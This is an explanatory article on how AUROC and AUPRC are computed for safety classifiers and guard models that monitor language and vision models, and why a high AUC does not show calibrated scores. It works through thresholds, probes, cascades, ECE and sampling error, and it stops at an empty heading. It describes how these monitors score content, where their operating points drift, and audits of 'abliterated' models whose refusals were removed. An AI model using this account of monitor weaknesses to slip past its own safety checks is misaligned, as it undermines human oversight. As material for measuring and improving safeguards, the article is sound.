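# AUC and the calibration of safety classifiers in language and vision models

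## What a safety classifier outputs and what calibration means

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to be harmful. The content can be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, an image, or an image with text. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their models to catch harmful requests and responses, and online platforms use them to moderate posts. Researchers often compare safety classifiers by the area under a curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank harmful items above benign ones. AUC does not measure calibration, a term used both for whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm and for whether the cut-off in use flags as many items as its operator intended.

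Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language or vision-language models that check another model's inputs or outputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the guard model reads only what the user wrote, from response classification, where it reads both the prompt and the answer. Most guard models first choose between safe and unsafe, and name a category of harm only if they choose unsafe. The binary choice matters most because content wrongly classified as safe gets through.

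Developers add these checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for Google DeepMind's monitors, which read the user's input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" at Anthropic, which checks the response in batches of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) as the model generates it. The classifier also sees the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question.

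The system around the classifier can let content through, block it, or pass it to a more careful check, so somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags an item. Some systems use two. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade in which a classifier that takes little compute decides the cases with very low and very high scores, and a language model handles those in between. With suitable thresholds, the language model runs on fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination still misses less than the language model alone. Cunningham and colleagues let their similarly lightweight first stage flag roughly a tenth of traffic, which is tolerable because a flag at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

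### Where the score comes from

The commonest way to get a score from a guard model is to read the probability of its first word. A language model produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, ask vision-language models to begin their answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. They then discard every other token and apply softmax to the two that remain. With u and s as the two logits, the score is

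p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s))).

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If u is 4 and s is 2.5, the score is about 0.82, and it would be the same for 14 and 12.5. Liu and colleagues use the same formula for text guard models, whose label tokens may be "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no", depending on the model.

Restricting the softmax to two tokens hides how much probability the model gave to all the others. Suppose the full softmax gives 2% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 97% to other tokens. After the restriction the score is 0.67, although the model was unlikely to give either label. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this with prompts that require a label as the first token, and they kept the full-vocabulary probabilities as a check. They also cite earlier findings that first-token probabilities can differ from the answer a model then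 writes.

Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of language models used as moderators, Hu (2026) has each model return a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10, which he rescales to between 0 and 1. This works even when token probabilities are unavailable. For example, the API for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini doesn't return them, so Hu could record only that model's verdict and stated confidence.

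The stated figure differs from a token probability. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, describes the output as a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", not a numeric probability. Ordinary generation does not tie those tokens to the odds of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating the two as interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Hu calls the stated figure a coarse self-report. With ten levels, many items share each value, and a threshold must flag all of them or none. An operator who wants to flag only one benign prompt in a thousand may find no level that does so.

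With both methods, it is easy to confuse confidence with harmfulness. Confidence is how sure the model is of its verdict, whether that verdict is "harmful" or "benign". A model that answers "benign" with confidence 0.9 has in effect given the item a harmfulness score of 0.1, and one has to make that conversion before ranking items by harmfulness or setting a threshold on it.

The remaining method uses a probe, which doesn't need a written answer. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. The probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) average one layer's activations over the tokens, rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, multiply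 by learned weights, and add a constant. The result is a projection onto one direction in the space of activations, and it can be any real number. A score of 3.1 means more harmful than 1.4, but the scores can't be interpreted as percentages.

Probes add little computation because they use activations that the monitored model computes anyway. There is less agreement on how to combine the tokens. Averaging over a long document dilutes a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. Cunningham and colleagues need a score at every point of an unfinished answer, so they average over a sliding window to prevent one odd token from getting the whole text flagged.

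Both teams put the probe's raw output through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function on the right-hand side of the formula above, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe's score then looks like a probability too. The sigmoid keeps the items in the same order and turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5.

The two-token softmax produces a score between 0 and 1 directly, a stated confidence does after rescaling, and a probe does only after the sigmoid. These scores look like probabilities only because they fall in that range. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their calibration study because the scores of these black-box tools "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

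### Counting the outcomes

Once a threshold is in place, each item ends up in one of four groups. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. (The numbers are invented, though harmful requests are usually a small minority of real traffic.)

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 99 false positives | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 9,801 true negatives | 9,821 |
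| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Together they make up the operating point. Some papers instead report a miss rate, which is one minus the TPR, and call the FPR the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold never lowers the TPR or the FPR.

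Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or 45%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the FPR seems low, because the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is only 1% in the table. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, such as the one Hu built, the same operating point would give a precision of about 99%. Changing only the mix of harmful and benign items changes precision but not TPR or FPR, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to precision in deployment.

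Accuracy fares worse still. The classifier in the table makes 119 errors, and a filter that never flagged anything would make 100. What justifies the classifier is that a missed harmful request costs more than a false alarm. Hu writes this trade as a formula,

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − TPR),

where π is the base rate and λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. With the numbers above, the classifier beats doing nothing once λ exceeds about 1.24. At λ = 10 its cost is 0.03, against 0.10 for the empty filter. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate and on a judgement about harm, and the scores alone cannot supply either.

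Operators often fix a tolerable false alarm rate and accept the resulting true positive rate. Under Shire and Kim's rule for a 1% target, the operator scores a set of benign prompts and sets the threshold at the lowest of those scores that at most 1% of the prompts reach or exceed. With 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. The rule needs no harmful examples, and the scores need not be probabilities. But the threshold depends on very few prompts, so a different sample of 1,000 can change it.

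Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This rate is measured over all conversations, not just benign ones, so it is not strictly an FPR. In the table, for example, the classifier flags 1.79% of all items at an FPR of 1%. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives on validation data, weighting false positives on ordinary benign traffic most heavily.

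### Three things called calibration

Probability calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the items that a calibrated safety classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration is a property of a population, not of any single item. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Similarly, a safety classifier that gave every prompt in the table a score of 0.01 would be calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

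Papers check calibration in two ways, which can disagree. Liu and colleagues compare a classifier's confidence in its chosen label with the share of labels that are correct, whereas Weng and colleagues compare its harmfulness score with the share of items that are harmful. Suppose a classifier scores 100 items at 0.9, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are. At a threshold of 0.5, it has 0.9 confidence in every label and gets 180 of 200 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Yet its harmfulness score is 0.1 too high in both groups. The second comparison is more demanding for a safety classifier because errors on items labeled harmful and items labeled benign cannot cancel in this way.

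Engineers who call a threshold calibrated usually mean that it produces the intended error rate. Shire and Kim say explicitly that "calibrated" refers to their guardrail's operating point, not to probability calibration. Cunningham and colleagues use the verb in the same sense when they calibrate thresholds to a refusal rate. A probe with raw scores between −5 and 12 can meet a 1% target exactly, even though its scores are not probabilities.

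If a classifier's scores are calibrated, its precision at a threshold of 0.8 is at least 80%, meaning that at least 80% of the items it flags are harmful. The share of benign items it flags, the false positive rate (FPR), also depends on how the scores are spread, which can change from one data source to the next. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on one benchmark and applied them to another. On the second benchmark, the uncorrected scores produced FPRs between 16.2% and 17.4%, averaged over seven models. Two sets of scores first corrected with labelled data did no better, at 17.4% and 19.5%.

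The last sense of "calibration" applies to the model that answers the user. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of vision-language models, uses "safety calibration" to mean a model's balance between answering harmful requests and refusing safe ones. It measures the share of unsafe queries that the model refuses or answers with a warning, and the share of safe queries that it answers without a warning. If a refusal or a warning counts as a flag, these rates are the TPR and one minus the FPR. They describe the model's operating point, but the test does not use a score from the model, set a target rate, or compare probabilities with frequencies. This is a loose use of "calibration", and a good result does not imply calibration in either of the other two senses.

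AUC does not directly measure any of the three kinds of calibration. AUROC, the version based on TPR and FPR, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, while AUPRC summarises precision against recall. Both use the scores only to order the items. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show the consequence for a related use of AUROC, measuring how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, where inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC also involves no threshold, as Shire and Kim observe, so it cannot show whether the threshold in use still flags 1% of benign prompts. The refusals that Geng and colleagues count have no scores to rank.

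## How AUC is computed and what it measures

AUROC summarises how well a classifier performs across all possible thresholds, not only the one in use. Calculating it requires only the items' scores and labels. Suppose a classifier gives five harmful prompts the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign prompts the scores 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

### From scores to a curve

With a threshold above 0.95, the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold drops past each score, the classifier flags one more prompt. Each harmful prompt flagged raises the TPR by a fifth, and each benign one raises the FPR by a fifth.

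| Threshold | Prompt newly flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | harmful | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | benign | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | harmful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | benign | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | benign | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
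| 0.05 | benign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. Here it rises from the origin to a TPR of 0.4, moves right to an FPR of 0.2, rises to 0.8, moves right to 0.4, rises to 1, and runs along the top. The area below it consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The strips' areas add up to 0.84, which is the AUROC.

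Random scores give a curve near the diagonal and an AUROC of about 0.5, while a classifier that scores every harmful item higher than every benign one has an AUROC of 1. A value well below 0.5 usually means that someone reversed the labels or the direction of the score. Reversing the direction of the ten scores above would give an AUROC of 0.16.

### Counting pairs

The same number comes from counting, with no curve at all. Five harmful and five benign prompts make 25 pairs. Only two harmful prompts outscore the benign prompt at 0.80, four outscore the one at 0.40, and all five outscore each of the other three. So the classifier orders 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 pairs correctly, and 21/25 is 0.84. In general, for h harmful items with scores x and b benign items with scores y,

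AUROC = (1 / (h × b)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where S is 1 if xᵢ is greater than yⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if xᵢ is smaller.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging methods. The double sum (21 in the example) is the statistic from the Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The equivalence holds however the scores are distributed, so it applies to a probe's unbounded raw scores as well as to token probabilities.

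An AUROC of 0.84 means that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one 84% of the time. Accuracy is a separate measure that depends on the threshold. The classifier labels eight of the ten prompts correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but only six at 0.9.

Ties matter for safety classifiers because some give coarse scores. Suppose the benign prompt at 0.40 had scored 0.60 instead, level with a harmful one. Three harmful prompts would outscore it and one would tie, so the count would be 20.5 and the AUROC 0.82. The threshold of 0.60 would flag both prompts at once and produce a sloping segment on the curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that one could also draw the harmful items of a tie first or the benign ones first, which would give an AUROC of 0.84 or 0.80 here. They note that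 plotting tools normally use the average or the lower bound.

A classifier that returns only a verdict is an extreme case of tied scores, because every example gets one of two values. It has one usable operating point, and its AUROC is the area below the straight lines joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. If the example classifier reported only whether each score exceeded 0.5, its AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.80, although its verdicts would be the same.

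Scales with a handful of levels lose less. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The pair count gave an AUC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. A model that states its confidence on Hu's ten-level scale is at a small disadvantage to one that returns token probabilities, because its answers are limited to ten levels.

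### The area under the precision-recall curve

AUPRC uses the last column of the table and is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Unlike the ROC curve, this curve can fall and then rise again. Precision drops to 0.67 when the classifier flags the benign prompt scored 0.80, then rises to 0.80 after it flags two more harmful prompts.

The usual way to compute the area is average precision. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, defines it as

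AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold. Flagging a benign item leaves recall where it was, so only the steps that add a harmful item count. In the example each of those adds 0.2 to recall, and the result is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.71), or 0.85.

That this is close to the AUROC is a coincidence. The chance level of AUPRC is the base rate, which is 0.5 for the ten prompts and, as Saito and Rehmsmeier calculate, 0.09 for a set with ten benign items to every harmful one. An AUPRC is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the base rate. (The rule holds for large sets. With only ten items, five of them harmful, random orderings average about 0.61.)

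AUPRC also penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily, as two other orderings of five harmful and five benign prompts show. The first has one benign prompt in second place, above four harmful ones. The second has four harmful prompts at the top and the fifth in ninth place, below four benign ones. Each ordering gets four pairs wrong, so both have an AUROC of 0.84, but the average precision is 0.81 for the first and 0.91 for the second. An operator who can review only a few flags has reason to prefer the second ordering, but one who must catch every harmful prompt would have to flag nine items under it and only six under the first.

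Two papers can report different AUPRCs for identical scores, because software differs in how it fills the gaps between points on the curve. Some tools join the points with straight lines, which "can be too optimistic" according to scikit-learn's documentation. On the ten prompts, straight lines give 0.83, slightly less than average precision, but they can overestimate the area when points are far apart, as happens with many ties. Suppose a classifier gives one harmful prompt a 10 and the other nine prompts a 5. Its curve has a point at recall 0.2 with precision 1, and another at recall 1 with precision 0.5. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.80, while average precision is 0.60.

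The straight line is wrong because precision doesn't fall evenly between such points. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the correct rule: add false positives in proportion to true positives, then compute precision from the counts. Midway between the two points, the classifier would have three true positives and 2.5 false positives, so its precision would be 0.55, compared with 0.75 on the straight line. With that rule, the area is 0.67.

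### Which two groups the score separates

Both areas measure how well a score separates two groups, which need not be harmful and benign content. Papers on AI safety report AUROCs for at least three different pairs of groups, sometimes describing them in similar words.

Most AUCs in research on guard models measure how well a classifier ranks content. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on language-model embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of comments from news sites. Crowdworkers had rated the comments for toxicity, and the team counted a comment as toxic if its rating was 0.5 or higher. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, meaning that a random toxic comment had an 85 to 90% chance of scoring higher than a random non-toxic one.

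*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to rank test runs of whole language models. Its tool, SimpleAudit, compares the safety of models for users who have no labelled test set. An auditor model questions the target model in eight Norwegian scenarios, and a judge model grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. A run's score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100. To check that the score responds to safety, the team ran the tool on ordinary models and on "abliterated" versions with their refusal behaviour removed. The AUROC is the chance that a random run of the ordinary model gets a safer score than a random run of the abliterated one. It was 0.89 or higher at every target size, as long as the judge and auditor were among the larger local models.

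That result is evidence that the tool can tell a safety-trained model from an abliterated one, whose refusals have been removed. It is much weaker evidence that the tool grades single conversations accurately. The same two larger judges gave a low-severity or passing grade to about 10% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded critical or high. GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. Averaging over eight scenarios hides such misses, because an abliterated model fails often enough to get a low score anyway.

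An AUROC can also measure how well a score separates a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, calls this "error AUROC" and uses it to study when an image classifier should decline to answer. That classifier sorts small pictures into ten classes such as cats and trucks and does not detect harmful content, but researchers can compute the same figure for a guard model to measure whether its confidence tends to be lower when its verdict is wrong.

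The ten prompts show how far the error AUROC can be from the AUROC for harmfulness. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes two errors. It flags the benign prompt scored 0.80, with a confidence of 0.80, and passes the harmful prompt scored 0.30, with a confidence of 0.70. The eight correct verdicts have confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60. Of the 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect verdict, the correct one has the higher confidence in nine and ties in two. Counting each tie as half, the error AUROC is 10/16, or 0.63, while the same scores separate harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.84.

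Error AUROCs are also hard to compare across guard models because each model makes different errors. A model that makes only a few mistakes, all on hard cases, might have a lower error AUROC than a weaker model with many obvious ones. Gogulapati avoids this problem by comparing different confidence measures for a single classifier, so the errors stay the same. To interpret a "safety AUC", a reader needs to know which groups it compares and whether each unit is a prompt, a verdict or a whole run of a model.

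### Comparing classifiers without choosing a threshold

The main reason to use AUC is that it needs no threshold. Sahoo and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because it describes discrimination whatever threshold an operator picks. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue more generally that an application can have many reasonable thresholds and the right one is rarely obvious, so a measure that covers all of them is convenient for comparing classifiers.

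Developers release safety classifiers with very different default settings. Suppose a rival classifier gives each of the ten prompts exactly half the score of the original. At a threshold of 0.25, the rival makes exactly the same decisions as the original does at 0.5. If both use a threshold of 0.5, however, the rival flags nothing while the original catches four of the five harmful prompts, so anyone who compared them at that setting would reject the rival. Both have an AUROC of 0.84. Meta's researchers used AUPRC to compare Llama Guard with other moderation tools for a similar reason.

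The same argument applies to operators who differ in strictness. The operators of a homework helper for children and a tool for security researchers will tolerate different numbers of false alarms, and a developer may want to know which classifier ranks prompts better before either operator has chosen a limit. Hanley and McNeil wanted to separate an imaging method's power to discriminate from the decisions people make with it, which depend on how common the disease is (π in Hu's cost formula) and how serious each kind of mistake is (λ).

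I would not stretch this to every difference in policy, though.

AUC removes differences in strictness between classifiers, but not differences in how their developers define harm. If two developers disagree about whether medical advice on overdoses is harmful, a single set of labels can match only one definition, and the classifier trained on the other will rank some pairs of examples incorrectly under those labels. AUC also requires a score for each example. A moderation service that returns only a verdict has a single operating point, and an AUROC computed from it mostly reflects the threshold its developer chose.

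### Sampling error

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of prompts would give a different one. Hanley and McNeil's formula for its standard error, with A for the AUROC, is

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (h × b) }.

Q₁ is the chance that two random harmful items both outscore one random benign item, and Q₂ is the chance that one random harmful item outscores two random benign items. They appear because the pairs are not independent, since a badly scored prompt puts many pairs in the wrong order. One can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A), which Hanley and McNeil found to be slightly conservative for areas of 0.8 or more.

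For the ten prompts, the approximations give a standard error of 0.13. Treating the 25 pairs as independent would give 0.07. With the standard error of 0.13, the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.58 to 1.10. It extends past 1, the highest possible AUC, and its lower end is not far above the chance level of 0.5.

With 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts and the same AUROC, the standard error falls to 0.013. But the total number of prompts is a poor guide to precision. A test set with 100 harmful and 9,900 benign prompts is ten times as large, but its standard error is 0.025, about twice as high. Adding more benign prompts would hardly reduce it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmful ones.

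The bootstrap is a common alternative to the standard error formula. One draws a random sample from the test set, with replacement and of the same size as the test set, and computes its AUROC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serve as the confidence interval. The method works equally well for AUPRC, and its interval never extends above 1.

When the observed separation is perfect, neither the bootstrap nor the standard error formula shows how uncertain the AUROC is. Gautam and colleagues calculated each AUROC by comparing ten runs of an ordinary model with ten of its abliterated version, and used 1,000 bootstrap samples. With the largest local model as both judge and auditor, the AUROC was 1.00 for two of the three target sizes. Every resample of perfectly separated runs is also perfectly separated, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, and the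 formula gives a standard error of zero.

Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric interval for areas near 1. A deliberately cautious version matches each ordinary run with one abliterated run, giving ten independent pairs, all in the right order. The 95% interval for the true AUROC then extends down to about 0.69. The contrast between the models is still clear, but twenty runs are too few to estimate the AUROC as precisely as "1.00" implies. The runs also share the same eight scenarios, so the interval reflects the randomness of rerunning the test but not how the result would change with other scenarios.

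### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

Showing that one classifier ranks better than another can take hundreds of items. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many a study needs when each method has its own separate sample. If the true AUROCs are 0.825 and 0.90, each method needs 176 positive and 176 negative items for an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A gap of 0.10 takes fewer items to detect when the AUROCs are higher, with 110 of each needed for 0.80 against 0.90, compared with 158 for 0.70 against 0.80.

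Safety researchers can usually do better, because they can run both classifiers on the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both AUROCs, and that shared part of the error cancels in the difference:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂).

Suppose two classifiers have AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.87, each measured on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. If they were scored on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.017 and the 95% interval would run from just below zero to 0.06, so the gap of 0.03 would be inconclusive. If they were scored on the same prompts and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.008 and the interval would run from about 0.015 to 0.045, which excludes zero. Checking whether two separately computed intervals overlap is therefore the wrong test for classifiers scored on the same prompts, because it ignores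 the covariance.

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives the standard method for estimating that covariance. The method first calculates the share of each item's pairs that are correctly ordered. In the ten-prompt example, the harmful prompts outscore 100%, 100%, 80%, 80% and 60% of the benign ones. The shares of harmful prompts that outscore each benign prompt are 40%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Both lists average 0.84. Dividing the variance of each list by its five items, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.14, close to the figure from Hanley and McNeil's approximation. A second classifier produces two lists of its own for the same prompts, and the covariances between matching lists are used to estimate the covariance between the two AUCs.

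A paired bootstrap serves the same purpose by resampling. It draws one set of items, computes both AUROCs on that set, records the difference, and repeats. Gogulapati did this 2,000 times with 10,000 test images, 708 of which the classifier had misclassified. He compared two measures of uncertainty: one minus the highest class probability, and entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Entropy had the higher error AUROC by 0.0003, with an interval from −0.00002 to 0.00067. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show which measure is better.

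In another comparison, adding a third signal, the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class, lowered the AUROC of a combined score by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The interval comes from resampling the test images, so it doesn't measure how much the AUROC varies between training runs. Gogulapati trained the classifier once, from one random seed, and notes that a second training run might not show the same effect. A claim that one way of training a classifier beats another therefore needs several runs of each.

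## Why a high AUC does not show calibrated probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so many different sets of scores have the same AUROC. Most of them are poorly calibrated as probabilities.

### Changing the scores but not their order

Take any strictly increasing function g, meaning that g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b, and replace every score x with g(x). A harmful item that outscored a benign one still does. Tied items stay tied, and a harmful item that scored lower still scores lower. So every term in the pair count keeps its value,

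S(g(xᵢ), g(yⱼ)) = S(xᵢ, yⱼ) for all i and j,

and the AUROC, which is the average of those terms, cannot change. AUPRC doesn't change either, because a falling threshold flags the same items in the same order. Halving the scores, adding a constant to them and passing them through a sigmoid are all strictly increasing changes. Rounding is not, since it can create ties.

The rival classifier that halved the ten scores kept the AUROC of 0.84, although it flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores average 0.2475, compared with 0.495 for the original scores and a base rate of 0.5, so they understate the risk by about half. Even a classifier that ranks prompts perfectly can be badly calibrated. If it gives every harmful prompt a score of 0.002 and every benign prompt 0.001, its AUROC is 1, but its scores put the probability that a harmful prompt is harmful at only 0.2%.

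A calibrated classifier can also have a low AUROC, so calibration and ranking need to be measured separately. A classifier that gives all ten prompts a score of 0.5 is calibrated, because half of them are harmful, but its AUROC is 0.5, because all 25 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt are tied.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

The usual way to check calibration is to group items with similar scores and compare each group's mean score with its share of harmful items. A reliability diagram plots each group's share against its mean score. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, and groups whose scores are too high lie below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the diagram does not show how many items are in each group, so a large gap may come from only a few items.

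Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |oₘ − cₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m, n is the total number of items, cₘ is the bin's mean score and oₘ is the fraction of its items that are harmful. Guo and colleagues instead define cₘ as the mean confidence in the chosen label and oₘ as the fraction of chosen labels that are correct. They also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap between cₘ and oₘ in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters.

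With two bins split at 0.5, the five low-scoring prompts in the example have a mean score of 0.21, and one of the five is harmful. The five high-scoring prompts have a mean of 0.78, and four are harmful. The gaps between mean score and harmful fraction are 0.01 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.015. Halving the scores puts all ten prompts in the lower bin and raises the ECE to 0.25.

### Faults of ECE

The ECE of 0.015 depends heavily on the choice of two bins. The same scores have an ECE of 0.175 with five equal-width bins and 0.315 with ten. With ten bins, all but one of the occupied bins contain a single prompt, whose share of harmful items can only be 0 or 1, so even a sensible score of 0.6 leaves a gap of at least 0.4. Wide bins can instead understate the error, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low can offset each other within a bin. Binning also affects reliability diagrams,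 and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) cites work in which minor changes to the bins gave drastically different diagrams.

Equal-width bins also work poorly when scores are skewed, as Berta, Bach and Jordan note in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023). Scores are usually skewed when harmful content is rare. A filter that scores all 10,000 prompts in the earlier table at 0 detects nothing, yet its ECE is an excellent-looking 0.01 because only 1% of the prompts are harmful. One remedy is to put the same number of items in each bin. Hu computed ECE with both kinds of bins and found the same ordering of models.

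Small samples inflate measured ECE. A classifier that scores everything at 0.5, on traffic that is exactly half harmful, has a true calibration error of zero. But a random test set of ten prompts usually doesn't contain exactly five harmful ones, so the measured ECE averages 0.12. With 1,000 prompts it averages 0.013. Using more bins increases the bias because each bin holds fewer items. Hu therefore pools his benchmarks, which have about 200 items each, before computing the main figure.

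Errors on the two labels can also cancel in the confidence version of ECE. In the earlier example of 200 items whose confidence matched their accuracy, that version gives 0, while the version based on harmfulness scores gives 0.1.

Hu also reports ECE separately for truly harmful and truly benign items. These figures can show which class a model is confidently wrong about, but they don't test calibration. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores 100 items at 0.8, 80 are harmful and 20 are benign. It is right about all the harmful items at confidence 0.8, a gap of 0.2 between accuracy and confidence, and wrong about all the benign ones, a gap of 0.8. The class-specific figures are therefore far from zero even though the classifier has no calibration error.

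### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins. With p for an item's score and y equal to 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is benign, they are

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), but NLL penalizes confident errors much more severely. Raising a benign prompt's score from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases its Brier penalty only from 0.98 to just under 1, while its NLL penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. A score of exactly 1 would make the NLL infinite.

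| Scores for the ten prompts | AUROC | ECE, two bins | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.015 | 0.479 | 0.162 |
| Halved | 0.84 | 0.253 | 0.667 | 0.245 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

Halving the scores leaves their ranking unchanged but makes their NLL and Brier score almost as bad as those of the constant score. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities give the best expected result, so scores more extreme than the true probabilities can't improve it.

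Training can improve a model's decisions while making its probabilities worse. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those images got worse. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the training NLL only by making the network more confident, which also makes it more confident on new examples that it gets wrong.

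Work since 2017 has complicated this account. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite theoretical results in which calibration does not simply worsen as models grow. They also cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning then worsen their calibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

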